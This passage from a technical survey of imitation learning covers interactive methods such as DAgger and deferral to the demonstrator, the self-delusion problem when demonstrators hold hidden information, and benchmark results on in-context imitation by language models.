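The assumption that Π contains the demonstrator's policy often fails, for example when a small network imitates a large one. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that asking the demonstrator does help in this case, though preventing errors from compounding is not the main reason.

Suppose the grid demonstrator follows an elaborate private pattern to choose between "down" and "left" whenever both lie on a shortest path. The learner has to represent this pattern to copy the demonstrator's actions, but it can match the demonstrator's return by representing only that both moves are equally good. That information is in the demonstrator's *value function* Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in situation s and following the demonstrator afterwards.

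The OVI algorithm learns a policy one step of the episode at a time. It runs the policy learned so far to reach that step and asks the demonstrator what it would do there. It then repeatedly picks the candidate value function that scores the demonstrator's choices furthest above the learner's, and makes the learner more likely to choose actions that this function scores highly. OVI never observes a reward. The number of questions it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions, however complicated the demonstrator's policy is.

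Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions in which any learner limited to recorded episodes needs a number of episodes proportional to the number of situations. This is because a learner that knows only values treats "down" and "left" alike. If the demonstrator always goes down, the learner also goes left, where it has no data.

In four simulated control tasks, the demonstrator was a network with two layers of 64 units, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. With 64 units, behaviour cloning and DAgger, a method that collects corrections on the learner's own states, both did well. Both got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI did well at every size. Corrections therefore do not make up for a learner's inability to represent the demonstrator's policy. In a separate artificial task, OVI matched the demonstrator's return, but its trajectories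 became no more similar to the demonstrator's, which is a failure if the goal is to copy the demonstrator's behaviour as well as its results.

### The model's own actions in the prompt

All these guarantees are for imitators whose weights were trained on the demonstrations. The inequality with E[L] holds for any predictor, including a language model with three routes in its prompt, but nothing ensures that L is small for a prompted model.

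An ideal Bayesian predictor would have a guarantee much like that of Foster and colleagues. It predicts each of the demonstrator's episodes from those before it. If the demonstrator z always makes the same choice in the same situation, the total log loss is at most log(1/p(z)), where p(z) is the predictor's prior probability for z. With a prior of one in a thousand, that is only 6.9. Over 100 episodes the average loss is at most 0.069, so the average gap in return is at most 7% of R. But language models are only roughly Bayesian, and their prior may not include the demonstrator, so the only way to know L is to measure it on held-out episodes. If L is near 1 or above, the result depends on how accurate the model is in the situations it reaches by itself, and the recordings contain no information about that.

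A prompted model also has a way of going wrong that an imitator with no memory lacks. After each step, its action becomes part of h, in the same format as the demonstrations, so it can copy its own mistakes. Take the two possible demonstrators from earlier, A, who picks the safe option 90% of the time, and B, who picks it 30% of the time. After three safe choices, the ideal predictor picks the risky option with probability 0.121. If it happens to do so and then counts that choice as the demonstrator's, the probability of another risky choice rises to 0.224. (What the demonstrator knew and the model cannot see makes this kind of update more harmful still.)

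Sinha and colleagues measured the effect of past mistakes directly, though in a task that didn't involve imitation. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, reached turn 15 without a mistake less than half the time. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even with an error-free history, so the length of the context also has an effect.

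The scoring makes this good evidence for copying. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total is wrong. An earlier mistake therefore changes the text in the context but doesn't make the next step harder, whereas a robot's misaligned grasp would. Larger models still showed the effect, but models that reason in writing before answering did not. Reasoning may not help an imitator as much, because the model in the addition task can check each step against the dictionary, while an imitator can only check against the rule it infers from the demonstrations. The repeated actions that Ruoss and colleagues saw in LMAct may be another example of this copying.

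In robotics, *ContextFlow* (2026) attributes compounding errors in earlier in-context imitators partly to the way they generate actions piece by piece, with each piece conditioned on the last. According to the paper, the problem is worse than in ordinary imitation because the test tasks use objects or arrangements that were not in the training data. The model therefore faces unfamiliar situations even before it makes a mistake.

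### Showing recoveries and correcting the model

The simplest remedy is to demonstrate recoveries. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) describes DART, which disturbs the demonstrator so that the recordings cover likely errors. In the grid, a program could occasionally push the player to a neighbouring square and record how the demonstrator gets back on course. Zhang and colleagues also analyse adding noise during the demonstrations, which requires no interaction with the learner.

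This is easy to do in a prompt because it only changes which episodes go in. But if a disturbance appears in the record as one of the demonstrator's moves, the model may learn to make it. The record should leave out the disturbance and show the new situation and the demonstrator's response to it.

Recoveries only help with mistakes that somebody anticipated. Ross and colleagues' method, *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), finds out which mistakes the learner actually makes:

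1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's episodes.
2. Let this policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what it would have done in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the data, train a new policy on everything and repeat.

With enough rounds, the best of the resulting policies satisfies

J(demonstrator) − J(learner) ≤ u · T · ε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on all the situations collected, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². If the demonstrator cannot recover from a mistake, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for ordinary behaviour cloning.

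A single round may be enough. Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, trained small networks to defend a goal in simulated air hockey, where the puck disappears from view for up to 400 milliseconds. The demonstrator was a larger network, and the first students learned from 20,000 of its episodes. The students then played 20,000 episodes themselves, the demonstrator labelled every step with the action it would have taken, and new students trained on both sets. Fan and Obst added this round because a student acting on its own can drift into situations that the original episodes hardly cover. The new students with a purely linear memory then saved about as many shots as the demonstrator, over the whole tested range of disappearances. (This does not show how much the corrections contributed, since the new students also had twice as many episodes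 to learn from.)

A person could not label 20,000 episodes, but a prompt needs far fewer. Someone could let the model attempt the task, write down what they would have done at the points where it went wrong, and add these corrections to D. The DAgger guarantee applies to any learner whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy. An exact Bayesian predictor nearly meets this condition, because its total log loss on the corrections exceeds that of any candidate z by at most log(1/p(z)). No comparable result covers actual language models.

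### Deferring when plausible demonstrators disagree

Both remedies let the learner make its mistakes first, which is acceptable in a simulator that can be restarted. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) covers an imitator that cannot start again, such as a sales representative writing to real clients. Whenever the imitator is unsure what the demonstrator would do, the demonstrator chooses the action instead.

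It keeps a posterior over possible demonstrators and updates it only on choices that the real demonstrator made, so its own actions never count as evidence. At each step it goes down the list of candidates from the most to the least probable. It takes a candidate seriously if its weight is at least α times the total weight of the list so far, including its own. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives it:

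π(a | h) = min_z π_z(a | h)

These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator hands the choice to the demonstrator.

With α = 0.01, B still has a weight of 0.036 after three safe choices in a row, so the imitator considers both A and B. It picks the safe option with probability 0.3, picks the risky one with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.6. After five safe choices, B's weight is 0.004, so the imitator drops B, follows A and stops asking.

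Cohen and colleagues prove four main things about this imitator:

- The probability of asking shrinks towards zero over time.
- The true demonstrator stays among the serious candidates for ever with probability at least 1 − α/p(z), where p(z) is its prior. In the example this is 98%.
- As long as it does, the imitator's own choices approach the demonstrator's probabilities.
- Under the same condition, an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge.

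The last result is unusual because it needs no list of bad events and no limit on how bad they are. It does require that the world respond to an action in the same way no matter who chose it.

In a simulation, the demonstrator recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator began by considering about half a million possible demonstrators. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a request, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client left in any of 20 runs.

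The proven bounds are far weaker than this performance. In the example with A and B, the bound on unlikely events over 100 steps is informative only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event is below about 1 in 10^4,600. The bound also leaves out the 2% chance that the imitator drops the true demonstrator. A smaller α reduces that chance but weakens the bound further. The theory also assumes that the true demonstrator is among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic for human demonstrators.

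*Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies a similar idea when no demonstrator is available to ask. The learner has recordings from one environment and unlabelled trajectories from another, which may respond differently to actions. It abstains where it cannot act reliably.

Both kinds of caution rely on disagreement between candidates, but a language model outputs a single set of probabilities in which any disagreement has been averaged away. Before seeing any choices, the predictor in the example gives the safe option a probability of 0.6. It would give the same probability if the demonstrator were known to pick the safe option 60% of the time, but it should ask for help only when the 0.6 reflects uncertainty about the demonstrator. One workaround would be to run the model several times with different subsets of the demonstrations and ask for help when the answers differ. Cohen and colleagues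 cite earlier experiments in which an imitator was more robust if it deferred when an ensemble disagreed. However, runs of the same language model share a prior, so they may all produce the same wrong action.

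## When the demonstrator knows what the model cannot see

So far, the model could usually see whatever the demonstrator's choices depended on, but demonstrators often know more than the model can see. A card player sees a hand that the record may leave out, and a driver may remember what is round the corner. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that when the demonstrator has such hidden information, even a perfect predictor of the demonstrator's actions can fail once it starts to act. The predictor treats its own actions as if someone with the hidden information had chosen them, and then draws false conclusions about the world, an error they call *self-delusion*.

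### Two boxes and a bet

The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always picks that box. To quantify the error, we can add a bet that is not in the paper. Before opening the chosen box, the demonstrator can take a bet that pays 10 if the prize is inside and loses 30 if it is not. Since the demonstrator is always right, every record shows a pick, an accepted bet and a prize.

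Anyone who sees the demonstrator pick box 1 should be certain that the prize is in box 1. An imitator that has learned to predict the records makes the same inference, which is correct as a prediction.

Now the imitator has to play without seeing the prize. It picks a box at random. If it then treats its own pick as it would treat the demonstrator's, it becomes certain that it is right and accepts the bet. It is right half the time, so its expected result is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, compared with 0 for declining. The bet is worth taking only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

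### Conditioning and intervening

Let θ be the location of the prize and a the pick. *Conditioning* on the pick means applying Bayes' rule to it:

P(θ | a) = P(θ) P(a | θ) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) P(a | θ′)

For box 1 this gives 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1. The calculation is right for the demonstrator's pick because the location of the prize determined it. It had no influence on the imitator's pick, so P(a | θ) is the same for both boxes and cancels:

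P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 0.5

The notation do(a) marks an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside instead of leaving it to its usual causes. In a causal diagram, an intervention removes the arrows that point into the variable:

- **Demonstrator picks:** prize location → pick, prize location → contents of the chosen box, pick → contents.
- **Imitator picks:** prize location → contents, pick → contents.

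Without the arrow from the prize location to the pick, the pick contains no information about the prize. Its result still does. If o is what the imitator finds in the box, the two posteriors are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

So an imitator can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator follows the same rule by updating only on the real demonstrator's choices. A Decision-Pretrained Transformer trained on random contexts also ends up with the second formula, because the terms for the choices in its context cancel.

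An imitator with the correct posterior can still accept the bet, because it does what the demonstrator would do, averaged over the possible locations of the prize. If the demonstrator would decline after a wrong pick, the imitator accepts half the time and loses 5 on average. If the demonstrator would accept out of habit, the imitator always accepts and loses 10, even though it has no false beliefs. The records do not show which the demonstrator would do, because they contain no wrong picks. The imitator would decline every time only if it weighed the payoffs or copied a demonstrator who also could not see the prize.

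### How failures can strengthen a false belief

Ortega and colleagues tested whether feedback corrects the error, using a bandit problem with five arms. One arm gives a reward 75% of the time, and each of the others does so 25% of the time. The demonstrator knows the best arm and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator is not told which arm is best but sees the reward after each pull.

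The paper shows three runs of 20 pulls for each way of treating past actions, with arm 1 as the best. When the imitator conditioned on its own actions, it found arm 1 in one run, stayed mostly on arm 2 in another, and pulled arm 3 nineteen times in the third. When it treated its actions as interventions, it tried several arms in all three runs and ended mostly on arm 1.

Three runs are only an illustration, but the pattern follows from the probabilities. The table shows how one pull changes the odds that the pulled arm, rather than a given other arm, is the best.

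| Result of the pull | Conditioning on the pull | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | multiplied by 18 | multiplied by 3 |
| No reward | multiplied by 2 | divided by 3 |

The pull itself multiplies the odds that the arm is best by 6, because the demonstrator pulls the best arm six times as often as any other. The failure only divides those odds by 3, so a failed pull doubles them. The imitator would therefore keep favouring the same arm however many times it failed.

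The problem is smaller with an unreliable demonstrator. If the demonstrator pulled the best arm only 25% of the time and each of the others 18.75%, each pull would favour the pulled arm by a factor of only 1.33, and an imitator on a bad arm would soon leave it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found this in a similar bandit when they varied the demonstrator's error rate and the noise in the feedback. After 2,000 steps, an imitator that conditioned on its own actions either matched the demonstrator or failed badly, and a small change in either setting could switch the outcome. It tolerated a wider range of feedback noise when the demonstrator made more errors. Where it failed, it kept repeating its first choice, which was right one time in five. Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*. An imitator that intervened succeeded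 at every setting except where the feedback was pure noise.

### Counterfactual teaching

Those imitators were exact Bayesian calculations, in which one can simply delete the factor P(a | θ). A trained network has no such factor to delete. Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training:

1. Draw a hidden fact θ and show it to the demonstrator but not to the network.
2. Let the network predict the demonstrator's next action, then sample its own action from that prediction.
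3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done at that point, and charge the network −log of the probability it gave to that answer.
4. Discard the answer, carry out the network's own action and add the result to the history. Train the network to predict this result in the usual way.

The third step is called *counterfactual teaching* because the training signal concerns an action that nobody took. It works because the network chose every action in the history without access to θ, so each action adds no information about θ to the history before it. The network therefore minimises its loss by treating only the effects of those actions as evidence about θ. With enough training, it predicts the demonstrator's action given do(past actions) and the past observations, and sampling from that prediction is posterior sampling.

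More demonstrations of the original kind cannot replace this. In the two-box records, the pick and the prize always agree, so more records would only strengthen the network's tendency to predict the prize from the pick. The recordings also cannot replace the demonstrator during training. If the network picks box 2 where the record has box 1, the rest of the record no longer applies. Switching to a record that starts with box 2 does not help, because in that record the prize is in box 2. Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone to be an open problem that requires assumptions about what the hidden facts might be.

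The procedure resembles DAgger. DAgger's advantage over ordinary imitation shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the demonstrator, but here the bias remains however good the predictor is. The guarantees of Foster and colleagues also do not apply, because the learner cannot represent a policy that depends on something it does not observe.

Counterfactual teaching also fails to teach the network when to gather information. Suppose a player can pay 1 to look inside a box before picking. Looking and then taking the bet would earn 9 every time. A demonstrator who already knows where the prize is never looks, so the network learns never to look either. It has the right beliefs about the prize, but no demonstration shows it how to improve them.

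The simplest remedy is to write the hidden fact, θ, into the observations. Once θ is visible, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. If θ will not be available when the model acts, the demonstrator should work without it too, so that the demonstrations show how to find it out. A third possibility is to let the model make some picks without knowing θ, then add the demonstrator's corrections to the prompt, as in DAgger. None of these remedies guarantees that a language model will draw the right inference, but the prompt would contain the evidence for it.

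### When later observations are enough

Sometimes an imitator can discover the hidden fact as it goes along. If the two-box game repeats with the prize in the same place, opening one box reveals the location for every later round. Swamy and colleagues prove that an imitator can then match the demonstrator's average reward per step, as the episode gets longer, under three conditions:

- The history eventually reveals enough about the hidden fact to act as the demonstrator would.
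- The imitator can recover from early mistakes at limited cost.
- It learned from histories containing its own actions, either by asking the demonstrator or by acting in the environment and matching the demonstrator's results.

For an imitator that can ask the demonstrator, Swamy and colleagues bound the gap per step by εH, where ε is the error that remains late in the episode and H is an upper limit on the performance lost in recovering from one mistake. For an imitator trained only on recordings, the bound adds up the errors from the whole episode, including the early ones, when it knew least. They construct problems where the gap is that large. The bandit shows that training on recordings can still succeed if the feedback is strong enough to outweigh the false evidence from the imitator's own actions.

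History is not enough if the observations never reveal the hidden fact, or if the imitator must make an irreversible decision first, such as a single bet before the box is opened. It is also not enough if the prize moves at random every round, because what the imitator learns is out of date by the next pick. But imitation can sometimes work when the hidden fact changes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the theory to hidden facts that vary within an episode and includes the setting of Swamy and colleagues as a special case.

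Swamy and colleagues also trained networks to control two simulated robots. The demonstrators knew how fast each robot should run. In one task the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and in the other it found out the target speed at step 200. Behaviour cloning performed worse with the last five steps of history than with only the current step. DAgger showed no similar drop, and it eventually predicted the demonstrator's actions better with history than without it. Whether history helped or hurt therefore depended on whose actions the training histories contained.

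### How this differs from causal confusion

In *causal confusion*, the imitator can see the reason for an action but relies on something that merely accompanies the action. The network that brakes when the dashboard brake light comes on has the pedestrian in the same image. Covering the dashboard solves the problem because the rest of the image is enough to drive well. Covering part of the input wouldn't help in the two-box game, because none of it shows where the prize is. A useful test for telling the two cases apart is whether any policy could match the demonstrator using only what the imitator sees.

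De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced causal confusion by adding the previous action to the observations, for example as a small number on the screen in Atari games. In Pong, this lowered the network's prediction error on held-out records but reduced its score when it played. More demonstrations helped on some tasks, though the network needed many more than a network that wasn't shown the previous action.

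Their solution is to train a single network that can act on any subset of the features, then find out by experiment which subset to use. One version runs the network with different subsets and favours those that earn more reward, using only the total for each episode. On two control tasks, a few tens of episodes recovered most of the lost performance. The other version asks the demonstrator about situations where the network's actions differ most between subsets. It needs no reward, but it was ineffective on the Atari games.

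Both problems can make an imitator repeat its last action, so they can be hard to tell apart from its behaviour. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* treats this repetition as causal confusion and tries to remove the influence of the previous action using recordings alone. Swamy and colleagues object that it is hard to guarantee such methods will work, because only interaction with the environment reliably prevents latching onto past actions. Their objection is convincing when the repetition comes from missing information, but a better choice of features may be enough when the recordings contain everything the demonstrator used.

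### Evidence from language models

Ortega and colleagues illustrate self-delusion in a language model with an invented conversation in which a fast-food assistant keeps announcing cheeseburgers after the customer has said that the menu is tacos. The available evidence is indirect, because no published experiment seems to put an informed demonstrator's records in a prompt and then make the model act without the demonstrator's information. Ruoss and colleagues kept such tasks out of LMAct partly because of the self-delusion problem.

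The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model solve mathematics problems with and without the full solution in view. Answers written with the solution in view contained an average of 8.8 expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "maybe", compared with 182.5 in the others. The researchers then trained the model on 800 correct answers, either all written with the solution in view or all written without it. Its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on answers written without the solution, and to 20.2% after training on those written with it. The answers written with the solution were also about a sixth as long, which may account for part of the larger fall.

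Training the model on its own answers did not solve the problem. In another experiment, the model wrote an answer, and a copy given the full solution supplied the target probabilities for each word, much as in counterfactual teaching. The model's AIME 2024 score still fell by about 40%. This would be expected if the informed copy, like the demonstrator who never looks in the box, never demonstrates searching. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) also found that showing the copy more of the solution left fewer points where the reasoning could branch. The effect was clear in models trained to reason at length but small in ordinary instruction-trained ones.

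Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, take a rule from robotics that a student can safely learn from a demonstrator with hidden information if the student can reconstruct that information from its own observations. Their example is a driving network that sees only camera images and successfully imitates one that was given the exact layout of the scene. The layout is largely visible in the images, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem is not visible in the question.

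Other experiments test whether models treat their own earlier outputs as evidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, gave Gemma 3 12B two-choice questions about the latitude of cities and then let it reconsider. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the prompt showed its original choice and in 32.5% when the prompt hid it. The original choice contains no new information about the city, so the model seems to give its own output undeserved weight. But the effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the choice to another model. This differs from self-delusion, in which the imitator fails to distinguish its own actions from somebody else's, because Gemma did distinguish them and gave more weight to its own.

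A model may also repeat an action simply because the action appears in the prompt. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, showed eight small models a failed move in Sokoban, Connect Four or Othello, together with a message that it had failed. On average, this made the failed move about four times as likely per token, although only four of the eight models showed the effect clearly. Nearly all the increase came from having the text of the move in the prompt. Describing the failure without quoting the move removed most of the increase, which suggests that the models were copying the move rather than acting on a false belief about the game. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) likewise found that models chose the most frequent action in the prompt, even when the prompt showed that another action gave a higher reward.

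Further training reduced the repetition in both studies. Gumaan compared successive versions of one model, OLMo 2 1B, and found that the repetition was already present after pretraining and mostly disappeared after training on preferences. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, reinforcement learning reduced the repetition but did not eliminate it.

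## Tests in games, text tasks and bandit problems

The grid used as the main example so far is the easiest of six tasks in the LMAct benchmark. The others are tic-tac-toe, chess, crosswords, making a simulated cheetah run and the Atari game Phoenix. Ruoss and colleagues tested eight models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in 2024, and ran 100 test episodes per setting. The number of demonstrations depended on how many fitted into the prompt, which could hold up to a million tokens. Images take up the most room. An episode of Phoenix contains 100 screens, or about 26,000 tokens in Google's format, and GPT-4o and o1 could fit only one episode.

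| Task | Demonstrator | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | shortest-path program | most models largely solved it in at least one format |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | program that plays perfectly | o1-mini and o1-preview matched the demonstrator after 256 demonstrations |
| Crosswords with easy clues | program that knows the answers | o1-preview and o1 filled in almost every word |
| Chess against a very weak program | the chess program Stockfish at full strength | every model lost most of its games |
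| Simulated cheetah | reinforcement learning agent | Gemini 1.5 Pro earned about half the demonstrator's return |
| Phoenix | reinforcement learning agent | no model beat random play |

In most cases the number of demonstrations made little difference, so the high scores in the table mostly reflect what the models could already do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 reached the target in the grid almost every time with a single demonstration, as long as they received the positions as text. The three Gemini models reached the target in at most 21–30% of episodes when given coordinates and one demonstration, but they improved steadily with more demonstrations.

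The largest effect was in tic-tac-toe. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and perfect play averages about 0.85 because some games start from positions where neither player can force a win. With one demonstration, o1-mini averaged 0.45 and o1-preview 0.36 at best. With 256, both played as well as the demonstrator. More of this improvement may come from copying than the scores suggest, since tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions and many of those in a new game will already have appeared in the 256 demonstrations. The average scores do not show how well the models played in positions absent from the prompt.

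In chess, adding more games to the prompt had almost no effect. Positions rarely recur after the opening, and the demonstrator chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations, but the record shows only the chosen moves. The Gemini 1.5 models often proposed illegal moves even when the prompt listed the legal ones. Demonstrations are even less useful in crosswords, because a solved puzzle shows the format but not the answers to other clues. With one demonstration, o1-preview scored 9.8 on puzzles of about ten words, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 2.0.

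The models played Phoenix badly because they hardly fired. Holding down the fire button produces only one shot, so a player has to release it and press it again. The models tended to keep choosing the same action, whereas random play pressed the button often. In more than 60% of its episodes without demonstrations, Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated a single action almost throughout, so it cannot have learned the habit from demonstrations. One demonstration helped most models slightly, but adding more did not help the Gemini models, the only ones with room for more in their prompts.

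All these scores measure return, so they do not show whether a model followed the demonstrator's policy.

### When more demonstrations make things worse

On two tasks, extra demonstrations made most models perform worse. In the cheetah task, where the model controls the cheetah by choosing six numbers at each step, one demonstration helped most models, but more than two lowered the score. In the grid task, most models got worse with more demonstrations when each observation was a text drawing of the whole board. Ruoss and colleagues call this effect *in-context interference*.

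With longer prompts, most models other than o1-preview still produced legal actions in the grid and with the cheetah, but the actions got worse. When the grid was given as coordinates, o1-preview solved it almost perfectly with one demonstration, but with two or more, nearly all its answers were invalid. The program replaced these with random legal moves, so nearly all the moves played were random. Ruoss and colleagues had found that the o1 models return nothing if they run out of room for their reasoning, which may have happened here.

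The length of the prompt is another possible explanation. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that, on reasoning problems, padding the prompt first improved accuracy and then lowered it below that of a prompt with no demonstrations. The paper attributes the drop both to the length of the context and to demonstrations distracting the model from the problem. Length does not seem to fully explain the grid results. A text drawing lists 144 squares and probably takes a few hundred tokens, which is not very different from the 258 that Gemini uses for an image. Yet Gemini 1.5 Pro improved with more demonstrations when they contained images and got worse when they contained drawings.

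The experiment's design may also have favoured short prompts. For each model and task, Ruoss and colleagues used prompts with one demonstration to decide whether to list the legal actions and whether to ask for brief reasoning before each move. They kept these settings for every other number of demonstrations, although settings that suit one demonstration may not suit 100. The settings had large effects on the cheetah task, where asking for reasoning lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 18.0 to 1.3, and describing the legal range of actions lowered GPT-4o's from 11.0 to 1.0. The researchers treat their results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

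In the replay control, nearly all the models could copy an episode from the prompt while the program stepped them through it. They could therefore usually read the observations, find their place in a recording and write the action correctly, so failures at these steps cannot explain most of the poor play. Exceptions besides o1-mini included Gemini 1.5 Flash, which failed completely to copy tic-tac-toe games shown as images, and o1-preview, which had trouble with the cheetah task. In those cases, the problem may lie in reading the record.

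But the control used only one episode, and a model could pass it by counting steps without looking at the observations. It also didn't test whether models can find the useful passage among hundreds of episodes, which is the ability we would most like to measure when extra demonstrations do harm. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether demonstrations are a poor way to convey a task or whether the models are bad at using a long, dense context.

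### Video demonstrations and the models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of LMAct on newer models. The closest test is *V-ICAL Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates 19 models on 342 tasks in 37 environments, mostly simple games. Each prompt contains one to four short video clips made by people, with every frame captioned with the action that led to it. The model then plays from a different starting point and sees only the screen. It never sees the reward, but the demonstrations do come with some information about what counts as doing well. The clips end with a label such as success or failure, and a short text explains anything the video cannot show, such as a hidden scoring rule.

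The best model, ByteDance's Seed-2.1-Pro, scored 54.4 out of 100. GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.7, and random play scored 14.0. People given the same clips and conditions scored 83.6. The test did not include Anthropic's models or GPT-6.

These scores do not show how much the clips contributed, so Fan and colleagues also ran four models without the clips. They repeated the comparison with detailed written rules, which included strategy advice.

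| Model | Basic rules, no video | Basic rules, video | Detailed rules, no video | Detailed rules, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.8 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.2 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 29.9 | 37.0 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 30.7 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 33.9 |

When models were given basic rules, the clips raised their scores by three points on average, a small part of the gap between the models and human players. This average slightly overstates the benefit, because Qwen3.5's score rose with the clips even though it passed fewer tasks (31%, compared with 37% without them). Seed-2.0-Lite gained the most from the clips, but it gained as much from written instructions. The clips added almost nothing once a model had those instructions.

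Fan and colleagues then had another model examine the play of three of the agents, and people who checked a sample agreed with 95% of its judgements. The agents usually acted on the rules of the game as the clips showed them, in 70–84% of cases. They made proper use of the demonstrated strategy, such as when to move or which target to go for, in only 14–32%. This resembles the difference between recognising a task and learning one, since the agents mostly knew what game they were playing but did not play it as the demonstrator did. (The audit looked only at behaviour, so some of the knowledge of the rules may have come from training.)

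Video demonstrations hurt performance in some games. In CartPole, where the player has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, models could do this from general knowledge of physics, but with a video they sometimes misjudged which way the pole was leaning. In two navigation games, models with a video more often mistook a failed action for a successful one. The videos were more useful in Acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum whose motion is less intuitive. Fan and colleagues conclude that a demonstration helps when the model's prior knowledge is inadequate and hurts when mistakes in reading the images outweigh its benefits.

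Poor vision is a large part of the problem here, so the benchmark is weaker evidence about imitation from text. Current models can use long text records. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which uses text games with invented rules, Kimi K3 averaged 48.0 with full records of its earlier attempts in the prompt and 31.9 without them. However, those records included scores and came from the model's own play rather than from demonstrations.

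### Household tasks in text

ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house. A typical task is to put a spray bottle on the toilet. The player types commands such as "go to cabinet 1" and reads what is there until they find the bottle. The game has six types of task: putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, cleaning an object, heating one, cooling one, and examining one.

ReAct (2022) is a widely used way to prompt models for this game. The prompt contains two worked examples of the same type of task, with written thoughts between the actions, such as "Now I find a spraybottle (2). Next, I need to take it." Its creators credited its success to this mixture of reasoning and acting. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested which features of these examples mattered.

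The thoughts mattered less than one would expect. Replacing them with a stock phrase containing no information about the task left the two GPT-3.5 models within four percentage points of their normal success rates and raised GPT-4's from 23.3% to 36.6%. Only Claude 3 Opus got clearly worse, falling from 56.6% to 30%. Moving all the thoughts to the start of each example improved the results of all three GPT models.

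The choice of examples mattered much more. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the same type (standard) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| One of the same type, one of another | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Two of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |
| One of each of the six types | 32.0 | did not fit | 23.3 | 50.0 |
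| Same type, objects renamed | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| Same type, shortest solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus attempted only 60 tasks each, so differences of a few points mean little, but the drop in the third row is far too large to be chance. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were retrieving something close to the answer from the prompt and adapting it, with little reasoning. If so, the prompt's writer has to do much of the model's work by supplying examples of nearly the same task.

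A simpler explanation for part of the collapse is that the basic prompt does not list the game's commands, so the model has to learn them from the examples. For tasks that required putting an object somewhere, the mismatched examples showed how to examine an object, which does not require putting anything down. For heating tasks, they showed how to put an object somewhere, which does not require heating. A person who had read only those examples might well have understood the task without knowing what to type.

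Two further tests suggest that this explanation is incomplete. In one, the examples showed how to put one object somewhere, and the task was to put two there. The prompt contained every necessary command, but GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9%. In the other, the examples for the plain "put" task were heating tasks, which also end with putting the object somewhere. The same model's success rate fell from 18% to zero. Both are failures of coverage, the third standard of success, on tasks that differed only slightly from the examples.

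Relying on the most similar example can be reasonable for imitation. An ideal Bayesian imitator that saw one example of each type of task would also give most weight to the one that matched, and the models performed well with that prompt. However, they could not carry over the parts that two types of task share.

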